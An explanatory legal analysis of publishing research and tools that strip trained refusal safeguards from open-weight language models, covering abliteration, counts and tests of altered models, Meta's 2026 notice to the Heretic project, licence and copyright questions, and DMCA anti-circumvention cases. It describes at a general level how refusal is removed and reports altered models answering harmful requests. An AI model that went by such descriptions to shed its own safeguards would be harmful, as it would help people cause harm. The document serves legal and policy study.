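# Legal treatment of research that removes safeguards from openly released AI models

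## What is removed, what is published, and which laws could apply

An open-weight AI model is a model whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and change. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Their developers train them to decline harmful requests, and this trained behaviour is the main safeguard in a downloaded model. Safeguard removal means changing the weights so that the safeguard no longer works. Researchers, hobbyists and a few businesses do this and publish the results, which range from academic papers to ready-to-use copies of the altered models.

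How far the law permits that publication is unsettled. Legislators wrote most of the rules a lawyer would consider first before the technology existed, with copied films and computer break-ins in mind. It is not obvious how those rules apply to a person who edits a file on a home computer and then tells others how to do it. Professional norms are not much clearer, since computer security researchers and biologists have argued for decades over what to withhold, and AI researchers have no settled custom of their own.

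### Weights, safety training and refusal

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and everything the finished model can do, from translation to chemistry, depends on them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found that the most common size among altered models (copies whose safeguards someone has removed) was about 8 billion parameters. A model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a mid-range gaming graphics card.

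A model fresh from this first stage will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a poison. Developers therefore add safety training. They have people rate the model's answers or supply examples of better and worse ones, then adjust the numbers further until the model refuses harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as the ability to translate, not in a separate program, so anyone who can edit the file can change it. The law firm Akerman, in a 2026 alert for companies that run such models, concluded that "safety alignment is a removable feature, not a structural property."

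Refusal also leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place, so removing safeguards mostly exposes abilities the model already had. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filtering resists tampering better when it removes a whole field of science. Filtering does little to make refusal itself durable.

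Removing safeguards is cheap and takes little expertise. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, broadcast in May 2026, new tools let people do it with an ordinary laptop. Much of the recent growth in removal comes from a family of methods commonly called abliteration, which edit a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

Jailbreaking and switching off filters are easy to confuse with removing safeguards from a model's weights. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that an unmodified model answers it instead of refusing. This leaves the weights unchanged and also works on closed models, though a company that runs its own model can often block the method. Filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Developers can release them with open weights, but users can leave them switched off.

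### Why the developer cannot patch, monitor or recall

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. That August, it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. According to Casper and colleagues, the model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest host for AI models, and OpenAI cannot take those copies back.

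A developer can publish a corrected version of a model, but as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it cannot guarantee that users will adopt it, and someone who wants a model without safeguards has every reason to keep the old file. Nor can the developer monitor use, because the model runs on the user's machine with no connection to the developer. Hosts can delete files, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. One person who removes the safeguards can also supply many others, because an altered copy spreads as easily as the original, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*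 includes tools for tracing harmful models in circulation among its priorities, on the ground that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

A developer that objects to altered copies of its open-weight model has no technical way to stop them, so it has to take legal action against whoever made the copy, whoever explained how to make it, or the host. The law therefore matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones.

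The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power to run, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors. A company that further trains a downloaded model on its own harmless data may also accidentally weaken the model's refusals. A rule against any weakening of a safeguard would apply to that company as well as to people who remove safeguards deliberately.

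Closing the weights would also have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues write that open release lets poorer institutions study and adapt systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. They put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### Four kinds of release

Suppose a university researcher downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards, and tests the original and the altered copy on the same few hundred harmful requests. The original refuses nearly all of them, and the copy answers nearly all of them. The researcher can now publish any of four things.

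A report of results gives the two refusal rates and the name of the model. Readers learn that the safeguard fails, and nothing about how to make it fail. (Such a report gives away somewhat more if it identifies altered copies that other people have already uploaded.)

A paper that sets out a method contains enough detail for a skilled reader to repeat the work. Other scientists need that detail to check the finding and build a defence against the method, and an imitator needs it to copy the work.

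An automated tool turns the method into software, which removes most of the need for skill. It may also work on models newer than the tool. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose removal project received a legal notice from Meta in 2026, claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

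An altered model uploaded to a host is ready to use once downloaded, and it contains the developer's own weights in modified form. A report or paper does not contain those weights, and a tool need not either. A developer that wants to bring a copyright claim against whoever published a paper or tool must therefore base the claim on something other than redistribution of the weights.

Publications do not always fit these categories. OpenAI's researchers removed the safeguards from gpt-oss as a test and published their results with an outline of their approach, which gave much less detail than an outsider would need to follow it. They did not release the altered weights.

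### How many altered models there are

NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Weidmann, the developer of one tool for altering models, told the Financial Times that month that its users had made more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that people had downloaded them 13 million times.

Sokhansanj made the most detailed count, with a cutoff of 9 September 2025. A program searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained any of a list of telltale words, then discarded image generators and other models that do not produce text. That left 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

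The total is higher than NPR's, although it is eight months older, because it covers every kind of safeguard removal and the search was broad. The search terms included "roleplay", which many people use for models that play characters in a story. Many repositories also hold compressed versions of a model that appears elsewhere on the list. Downloads can exceed users, since one person who rents a new cloud machine every day will download the same file every day. Hugging Face hosted over 2 million models at the time, so the 8,608 made up less than half of one percent, and one popular unaltered Qwen model alone had 38.4 million downloads.

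The concentration of downloads may matter most for the law. Twenty accounts had 85.8 percent of the recorded downloads, and five had 60.6 percent. Most of the busiest accounts seem to belong to individuals or small groups, some of them pseudonymous. A host or claimant that wanted to cut the supply would have few accounts to act against, at least until the files moved elsewhere.

Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, to test whether they had lost their safeguards, and to 5 unaltered models for comparison. Another model, GPT-5, graded the answers, and on a sample of 300 its grades matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.3 percent of cases. The altered models complied, wholly or in part, with 80.0 percent of the requests on average. The unaltered models complied with 19.2 percent, or about 14 percent if one badly trained model is excluded. Model size made no consistent difference.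 Compliance with requests for plainly harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding the elderly, rose from almost none to more than 75 percent.

The gap is too large to attribute to the choice of models, even though the sample had only 20, picked by a script largely by size and recency within each model family. The 80 percent figure is harder to interpret. Sokhansanj drew some of the requests from Chinese content rules, so a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty counts as unsafe output, as does the fraud script. The grading also recorded whether a model complied with a request, not whether its answer would have helped a criminal.

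### Who publishes, and why

Some people remove safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is without them. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused, which is little help in judging the risk from an attacker who will alter it first. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed its refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The altered model refused almost nothing. Overall, it still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, it was at most marginally better than open-weight models already available. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model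 whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Others want to build safeguards that last, and the case for publishing methods is strongest here. Inventors of tamper-resistant training often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the protection fails much sooner when independent teams attack it. Without those teams, and enough published detail for them to work from, nobody would correct the inventors' figures, and a company might rely on them when deciding to release a dangerous model.

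Security testing is a third reason. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that altered models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher suggested that police could use them to simulate attacks. In April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, let members of Congress question altered models (NCITE, 2026). The chair of the House Homeland Security Committee asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. A ban on possessing altered models, with no exceptions, would have made that demonstration an offence.

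Another reason for removing safeguards is opposition to censorship. Weidmann told NPR that he objected to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, and argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His position may be reckless, given the scattered evidence of criminal use, but safety training does cover more than weapons and fraud, as in the case of the poem about Taiwan.

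Finally, some people remove safeguards for money. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a business that began selling subscriptions to altered models in September 2026.

These motives do not correspond to the four kinds of release. A security tester may upload an altered model so that colleagues can repeat a test, and an opponent of censorship may write a careful paper. A legal rule based on the publisher's purpose will therefore classify the same cases differently from one based on what is published.

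### The laws that might apply

Four bodies of law could bear on all this, and none of them covers the whole of it.

- Copyright lets an owner control the copying and adaptation of a protected work, and a licence sets the terms on which others may use it, as Meta's comparatively restrictive licences do for Llama, though whether copyright protects model weights at all is open to dispute.
- Anti-circumvention law, in the United States section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress enacted in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, bans circumvention (bypassing, removing or disabling a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, without the owner's authority) and separately bans trafficking in tools or services for it.
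- Computer crime statutes, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, punish unauthorised access to computers, which describes a tester who breaks into a company's server far better than one who edits a downloaded file at home.
- AI-specific statutes, of which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest, place duties on those who develop or supply AI models and systems, and in some cases on those who modify them, whether or not anyone's copyright is at stake.

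## Meta's 2026 legal notice to a safeguard-removal project

In May 2026 a company acting for Meta emailed a legal notice to the Heretic project, which publishes free software for removing safeguards from AI models and had also been distributing altered copies of Meta's Llama models. The project deleted the Llama copies and kept the software online. Whether Meta could have compelled the deletion, or demanded the removal of the software, depends on the terms people accept when they download Llama and on whether copyright can protect model weights, the numbers a computer calculates during training.

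### The notice and the reply

The project announced the notice on a Reddit forum for people who run language models at home, and technology sites paraphrased the announcement. According to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the notice concerned derivatives of Llama, which the project removed from every model repository it controlled. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* adds that a services provider representing Meta sent the notice.

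The announcement was partly a joke. The project said it was "recanting" the models. It remarked that Llama ranked among the 200 best language models, behind 168 others from 23 competitors, and that Meta faced lawsuits over how it had made Llama. It also promised to help keep AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity". AI-RADAR recognised the sarcasm. Techyon reported both the ranking and the promise as if the project had meant them seriously, which is a reason not to rely on Techyon's wording for finer details.

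Beyond this, the accounts are guesswork. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* said that the full legal claims were not public and "likely" involved Llama's custom licence. That is a sensible guess, but it does not establish which versions of Llama Meta complained about, which clause it relied on, or whether it alleged infringement, breach of contract or misuse of the Llama name. It is also unclear whether Meta asked for anything besides the removal of models. The project's conduct suggests that it did not, since the project gave up the Llama copies and added a German host for its software in the same announcement.

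For a Financial Times report that The Irish Times carried on 25 May, journalists used Heretic to strip the safeguards from Llama 3.3. It took them less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, and the altered model then discussed subjects that the original had refused. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said that it assesses open models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigation. Neither this report nor NPR's, six days later, mentions the notice, so what is publicly known about it comes from the project itself.

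Weidmann, Heretic's developer, told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available in case hosts started taking altered models down. The project later released a system for keeping local backups of such models. AI-RADAR's *Heretic Grimoire* connects this release with the legal notices and critical press the project had received. No lawsuit by Meta against the project was publicly known by early December 2026.

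### What a person who downloads Llama agrees to

Meta's licences do not forbid modifying Llama. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets anyone use, copy, distribute and modify the model free of charge, and people own their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. In its answers to developers' questions, Meta confirms that they may train Llama for languages it does not officially support if they comply with the licence and the acceptable use policy.

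Anyone who distributes a modified copy must include the licence and an attribution notice, display "Built with Llama", and begin the new model's name with "Llama". An altered model uploaded under another name breaches these terms regardless of how it answers questions about poisons. Meta may object even more to an uploader who complies, because the required name puts its brand on a model that will answer those questions.

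Clause 1(h) of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the licence incorporates, forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", to enable functions that Meta has disabled, or to facilitate either. Trained refusal seems to count as a safety measure on any natural reading. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) documents that many developers describe training on human feedback as a way to keep a model's answers within their use policies.

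The word "intentionally" excludes a company that further trains Llama on harmless data and weakens its refusals by accident. Meta left that word out of a nearly identical clause for Chameleon, another of its models. The word "facilitate" broadens the clause, because it could cover a licensee who writes a tool, or perhaps a sufficiently detailed paper, but never uploads a model.

The clause itself makes no exception for research. A university researcher who alters Llama 4 only to report its refusal rates breaches the clause as soon as they make the altered copy, before publishing anything. A journalist who repeated the Financial Times test on Llama 4 would also breach it.

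Other terms depend on what people do with the model. For instance, the policy prohibits creating malware. Meta also requires users to disclose known dangers of their AI systems to end users, according to a public licence database's copy of the Llama 4 terms. An uploader who states plainly that the model no longer refuses has arguably met that requirement.

The terms vary by release because Meta publishes a separate licence and policy for each Llama generation. A claim against Heretic would first have to establish which Llama model it altered. Clause 1(h) of the Llama 4 policy would not support a claim over an altered copy of an earlier model whose policy lacked that clause.

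### Broken promise or infringement

A licence permits someone to do what copyright would otherwise reserve to the owner, and it usually contains promises as well. Acting outside the permission infringes copyright, but breaking a promise while staying within the permission is only a breach of contract.

Contract and copyright claims offer different remedies. Contract damages compensate for a loss, which Meta would have trouble proving on a model it gives away, though it could ask a court to order the project to stop. An American copyright owner who registered the work in time can instead claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving any loss. Unlike a contract, copyright also binds people who never agreed to it.

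The leading American case on the difference between breaching a licence and infringing copyright is *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), about World of Warcraft players who ran an automated program against the game's terms of use. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the players had breached a contract but had not infringed copyright. A breach counts as infringement only if the term limits the scope of the licence and the breach involves something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or adapting the work.

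Altering and uploading a model would meet the requirement about reserved acts, assuming copyright protects the weights at all. It is much more doubtful that clause 1(h) limits the scope of the licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another federal appeals court, applying California law, treated the terms of an open-source licence as limits on permission because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met them. California law also governs the Llama 3.2 licence, but its grant has no such proviso. A separate paragraph states that use "must" adhere to the policy, which reads like a promise.

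Meta's lawyers wrote explicit limits on the rights granted in other Llama licence clauses. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, a company with more than 700 million monthly users is "not authorized" to exercise any rights until Meta grants them. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes a Llama 4 clause under which the rights to multimodal models "are not being granted" to people domiciled in the European Union. Because Meta stated these limits explicitly, a court would probably read the ban on removing safety measures as a promise by the user rather than a limit on the rights granted. However, the licence is described in its own text as "limited", and a judge could take that word as support for the opposite reading.

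Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaches it, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. Any copy they make afterwards would be unlicensed and would infringe any copyright that exists in the model. An email could be enough to terminate the licence, and the May 2026 notice may have done so, but its text is not public.

Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) surveyed terms like these and found that model developers had suspended some accounts but had never sued for damages or an injunction to enforce them. They thought the developers had good reason not to sue. US copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and judges disagree about how many contract claims it overrides. A ban on removing safety measures is more likely to survive than a ban on building competing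 models, since it does not simply restrict copying. Even then, Meta would have a contract claim only against people who agreed to the contract.

### Whether anyone owns copyright in weights

Termination gives Meta a copyright claim only if the weights are a copyrighted work, and no court is known to have decided whether they are. Judges have so far ruled on whether weights contain other people's works. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so reproduced them, while the High Court in London found that an image generator's weights stored no copies of the photographs used to train it.

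US copyright requires a human author. The engineers who made Llama chose its design, training data and measure of success, but they did not choose the values of its weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that this lack of direct human authorship "strongly suggests" that weights fall outside copyright, as most purely AI-generated text and images do.

A developer could compare itself to a photographer, who owns a photograph without placing each grain of silver on the film, but the comparison looks weak. Courts protect photographs because the photographer's choices of pose, light and framing are visible in the result. Engineers do steer a model towards certain kinds of answers, by collecting suitable examples and training until it produces them. However, they do not know what weights will result, and a second training run from a different random start would yield different weights and a model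 that behaves much the same.

Compiled software is harder to distinguish from weights, because copyright protects it even though a machine generates the ones and zeros. But those ones and zeros translate source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights do not translate the training program, which is short and could produce countless different models. If weights translate anything, it is the training data, most of which other people wrote. That argument is awkward for Meta because a US copyright in a work built on earlier works does not cover any part that uses them unlawfully, and authors have sued Meta over its use of their writing as training data.

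Another obstacle to copyright in model weights is that they exist to make a machine work. US copyright does not cover a "procedure, process, system, method of operation", whatever form it takes. Courts do protect computer programs, which are also functional, at least against wholesale copying, and people who share Llama copy it wholesale. Henderson and Lemley reject this comparison because, in their view, copying weights is not like copying an entire program in object code.

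A developer might make the narrower claim that copyright protects its model's weights as a compilation. Copyright can protect a collection of facts if somebody chose or ordered them with a little creativity, but in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the US Supreme Court refused that protection to an alphabetical telephone directory, however much labour the publisher had put into it. The design of the network fixes the order of a model's weights, and training fixes their values, so it is hard to point to a human selection. The developer's choice of training data could support a copyright in the dataset, which Meta has not released.

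Another possibility is a separate right in European law that protects investment in a database even when nobody counts as its author. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that this right could arguably cover weights, since they are a collection of numbers that a user can retrieve individually. This argument faces serious difficulties. The EU Court of Justice has held since 2004 that the right covers money spent gathering or checking existing data, not money spent creating data, and training creates the weights. The items in a database must also have some value on their own, and a single weight means nothing without the others. Finally, the right belongs only to makers based in the European Union, which would seem to exclude a model that an American company paid for.

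Trade secret law protects the weights of closed models well, and a company would probably rely on it if an employee stole them. But the law requires the owner to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Meta ended any secrecy Llama's weights had when it released them, because anyone may accept the licence required to download them from its site and then pass copies on.

The case for copyright in model weights is therefore weak in the United States and not much stronger in the EU. But the question is unsettled, so a copyright claim can still frighten a defendant who cannot afford to litigate it.

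### Changing a program's variables: *Sony v Datel*

If weights are nonetheless protected, or a developer claims protection for the whole model, including its software, the closest ruling on altering numbers that a program uses comes from a case about video games. Datel sold add-on software for Sony's PlayStation Portable console. In one racing game, players could normally use a speed boost only occasionally and had to earn some of the drivers. Datel's software made the boost unlimited and unlocked the drivers immediately. It did not change Sony's code, but overwrote some of the values that the game stored in the console's memory while running, such as how much boost remained.

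Sony sued in Germany, arguing that Datel had altered Sony's program without permission, and the German Federal Court of Justice referred the question to the EU Court of Justice as case C-159/23. In October 2024 the EU court rejected Sony's interpretation of the EU directive on computer programs. The directive protects a program's source code and object code because anyone who has them can reproduce the program. It does not protect the content of variables the program places in memory and uses as it runs, as long as that content does not allow anyone to reproduce or create the program.

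A similar argument can easily be made about language models. A fairly small program reads the weights and does arithmetic with them to produce text. Removing safeguards changes the weights but leaves the program as it was. On this view, Weidmann is in Datel's position, because both supply software that lets users make a product on their own machines behave in ways its maker did not intend.

The analogy holds much better for the tool than for an altered model. The values that Datel's software changed were generated by the game during play and vanished when the player switched the console off, whereas weights are a permanent file that the developer made and shipped. Datel distributed nothing of Sony's, but a person who uploads an altered Llama distributes billions of Meta's weights, mostly as Meta released them. The court's proviso about reproduction also weakens the analogy, since anyone who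 has a model's weights has nearly everything needed to reproduce the model. The ruling interprets only the directive on computer programs, so it leaves open whether some other right protects weights in Europe.

American courts made much the same distinction thirty years earlier. In *Lewis Galoob Toys v. Nintendo* (1992), the Ninth Circuit allowed the sale of a device that changed values in Nintendo games, for example to give players extra lives. The court held that the device did not create an infringing derivative work, partly because the changed game never took a permanent form. An altered model does take a permanent form when it is saved to disk.

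### Takedown at hosts

A company can usually get altered copies removed without winning any of these arguments, because the host has a strong incentive to comply with a takedown notice and little reason to investigate it. Section 512 of the US copyright statute, another part of the DMCA, shields a host from damages for infringing files that its users upload if, among other conditions, it removes them promptly after a proper notice. The sender has to identify the work and the file and declare a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use.

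Meta has used the takedown procedure for a language model before. In 2023, the same month the original LLaMA weights leaked, it sent GitHub a notice about a script that downloaded them from elsewhere. In the notice, Meta (2023) made the good-faith declaration, asked GitHub to cut off access to the material and act against the account holder, and swore under penalty of perjury that it represented the rights owner. GitHub took the script down. A takedown notice has therefore already removed code that contained no weights, although that code was meant to deliver Meta's own files, and a general-purpose tool for removing safeguards does not do that.

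An uploader who thinks a notice is mistaken can send a counter-notice, and the host must then restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The counter-notice must include the uploader's name, address and consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Some of the busiest uploaders of altered models use pseudonyms, and few of them are likely to give up their anonymity to restore one model among dozens.

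The law punishes a false notice only when the sender knowingly misrepresents that a file infringes. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, but Meta can honestly believe that it does. This reasoning does not extend to a notice based purely on breach of contract, because section 512 covers only copyright claims.

According to public accounts, Meta's representative wrote directly to the Heretic project, which then deleted the models itself, so there was no host's decision to contest. The project announced a copy of its software on a German host, but there are no reports that it moved the Llama models there. Moving them would not have put them out of reach of a legal notice, since the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts in Germany to accept and act on notices of illegal content.

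### How far a licence reaches

The project removed the Llama derivatives from its own repositories. Users of the tool had made thousands of other altered models from several companies' originals, and most of those were presumably in accounts that Weidmann did not control. Meta could send notices to the holders of Llama copies one by one, but that would not affect altered versions of other companies' models.

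Licence terms are harder to enforce against people who get the model from someone other than Meta. The Llama 3.2 licence treats anyone who uses or distributes the model as having accepted its terms, and Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* does the same for anyone who accesses Llama 3. American courts generally want evidence that a person had fair notice of the terms and did something to agree to them. Someone who downloads an altered copy from a stranger, with the licence file missing, has a good argument that no contract exists. Meta would then have to rely on copyright law, which has its own uncertainties.

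Copyright protects no method, not even one that its own inventor describes, so it gives Meta no claim against a paper that explains how to remove safeguards. A copyright owner can sometimes hold a toolmaker responsible for what users do, but the US Supreme Court refused to do this for the video recorder in 1984, because people had plenty of lawful uses for it. It made an exception in 2005 for companies that actively encourage infringement. A tool that works on many developers' models has lawful uses whenever the licence of the model in question permits the alteration. That leaves the word "facilitate" in Meta's use policy, which might catch a toolmaker who had accepted a Llama licence but could not touch one who never had. (Section 1201 might reach a tool by a different route.)

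Many open-weight models come with licences that permit modification, including the removal of safeguards. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that Alibaba also uses for many of its Qwen models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the shorter MIT licence. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes on a modified copy to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Neither mentions safety measures or restricts what people use the model for. These licences attract users because they are easy to understand without a lawyer, but a developer that chooses one gives up the claim that Meta seems to have made against Heretic.

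*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of laptop-sized models, on 10 August 2026, along with an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the size as 30 billion parameters and the licence as Apache 2.0. Amanda Brock, who runs the open-technology group OpenUK, called the terms "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). The licence allows someone to remove Muse Glimmer's safeguards and upload the result if they attach the licence and mark their changes.

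## The DVD code and music watermark cases on publishing circumvention methods

Copyright gives a developer no claim against a paper that explains safeguard removal, and only a doubtful one against a tool. Section 1201, the US anti-circumvention provision, could reach further, because Congress wrote part of it to cover people who supply tools but copy nothing themselves. Within three years of its enactment, film studios had used it to sue a magazine publisher over a program that unlocked DVDs, and the record industry had used it to threaten researchers over an academic paper.

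Trained refusal probably does not count as an access control, so section 1201 may not cover safeguard removal. The early cases matter even so, because a legislature could easily copy the statute's structure to ban removal tools, and American judges would turn to those cases to decide whether the new ban was constitutional.

### What section 1201 bans

The statute, whose text appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, contains three main bans. Subsection (a)(1) forbids circumventing an access control, such as the login on a film streaming service. Subsection (a)(2) forbids trafficking in tools for doing that. Subsection (b) forbids trafficking in tools that defeat copy controls, which let people view a work but stop them from copying it or otherwise infringing the owner's rights. Congress did not ban the act of defeating a copy control, since anyone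 who then copies the work unlawfully already infringes copyright.

The word "trafficking" suggests commerce, but the ban also covers someone who offers a tool to the public for nothing. It applies to any technology, product, service, device or component that meets one of three conditions:

- its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention;
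- the supplier, or someone working with the supplier, knowingly markets it for circumvention.

An ordinary file editor meets none of these conditions. A program that only removes a lock probably meets the first two, however it is marketed. The marketing condition can apply to a tool with many legitimate uses, so how developers describe their software may determine whether it is lawful.

The permanent exceptions for research are narrow. A person doing encryption research may break the encryption on a lawfully obtained copy if the research requires it, if they first tried to get permission, and if they break no other law. A court must consider their training, whether they told the copyright owner what they found, and whether they published it in a way that advances knowledge or one that helps infringers. They may give their tools only to collaborators and to people checking the results. The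 exception would not help someone who studies refusals, because it covers the scrambling of information by mathematical formulas, and safety training does not scramble information. The temporary exemptions that officials grant every three years apply only to the act of circumvention, not to trafficking.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses and the violator's profits, or instead claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act, device or offer. If a court counted every copy of a tool separately, a person who gave away 1,000 copies could owe up to $2.5 million. Judges can triple the award for a repeat violation within three years, and can reduce it for someone who had no reason to know they were breaking the law. They can also issue injunctions, but not prior restraints (orders or rules that stop speech before it happens) on constitutionally protected speech.

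A violation of section 1201 is a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, and twice that for later ones. If the section covered safeguard removal, a hobbyist who gave a tool away would risk a lawsuit but probably not prosecution, while a business that sold removal as a service would risk both.

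### The DVD code

Film studios began selling encrypted DVDs in 1997 and gave the decryption keys only to manufacturers who promised to keep them secret. According to the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a Norwegian teenager named Jon Johansen and two people he met online extracted the keys from a licensed player in September 1999. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted a disc and saved the film as an ordinary file. He was apparently trying to play DVDs on the Linux operating system, which had no licensed player.

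Two months later Eric Corley, publisher of the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, put an article on its website about how the encryption had failed. He attached DeCSS and linked to other sites that offered it. Corley testified that journalists have to show their evidence and that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture.

Hundreds of sites had posted the program by the time eight studios sued in January 2000. A judge quickly ordered Corley to take it down. He complied, but kept the links and urged others to post copies. After a trial without a jury, Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for the studios on 17 August 2000 in *Universal v. Reimerdes*. The ruling is included in Open Casebook's *Code As Speech*, a set of readings for law students.

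Kaplan rejected every defence based on the statute. He ruled that the encryption counted as an access control even though a teenager had broken it easily. He also found no defence in Johansen's wish for a Linux player, or in the fact that some people would use DeCSS for fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. He banned Corley from posting the program, partly to warn others, although the studios had only indirect evidence that it had increased piracy and anyone could still find it elsewhere.

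Corley appealed, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer code. In November 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, agreed that it does but still upheld the injunction. The judges reasoned that a recipe is speech even though carrying it out takes an oven, and that programmers learn from one another's programs much as musicians learn from scores. They also treated code as partly functional, because a program can produce its result at the click of a mouse for someone who understands none of it, whereas a recipe does nothing until a cook reads it, understands it and decides to act.

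How much protection speech receives depends on why the government restricts it. A law that targets the content of speech faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws pass this test. A law that burdens speech only incidentally faces intermediate scrutiny, so the government's interest must be substantial and unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Second Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny because the ban applied to DeCSS for what it made a computer do, regardless of what it taught a reader. The judges compared the ban to one on skeleton keys that happen to have slogans engraved on them.

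This reasoning is weakest on causation, because a program on a website harms no one until somebody chooses to run it. Kaplan answered that many people will use any program that breaks copy protection, and that each of them can pass on perfect copies of both the program and the film. He was probably right about DVDs, but his answer depends on how that technology spreads and what people do with it, so a court would have to reassess both for a different technology.

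The judges found linking a harder question. Strict liability for linking would have made website owners afraid to link to any page that might contain DeCSS, so Kaplan required clear and convincing evidence that whoever was responsible for a link knew the program was on the other site, knew it was unlawful to offer it, and created or kept the link in order to spread it. Corley had openly met all three conditions. The Second Circuit upheld the order without deciding whether the Constitution requires so strict a test, but it rejected Corley's argument that the studios also had to prove he intended harm.

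The injunction covered the program and the links. It did not require Corley to remove the article, although the article explained how the encryption had been cracked.

### The music watermark paper

While the studios were suing Corley, a record industry group called the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) challenged the public to defeat its preferred schemes for watermarking music. SDMI wanted to hide watermarks, which are faint signals, in recordings so that music players would detect them and refuse unauthorised copies. It issued the challenge in September 2000, according to Linux Today's *EFF, Edward Felten Launch Case Challenging the DMCA*. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his team soon announced that they had cracked all four watermarks. Salon (2001) reported that they gave up their chance at the challenge's prize and decided to publish a paper instead.

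An academic workshop accepted the paper, *Reading Between the Lines*, for April 2001, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that later represented Felten. On 9 April, Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), wrote to Felten. The RIAA (2001) conceded that Felten's team seemed to want to stop SDMI from adopting a flawed system, but warned that publication would violate the agreement he had clicked through to enter the challenge and would expose the team to "enforcement actions under the DMCA".

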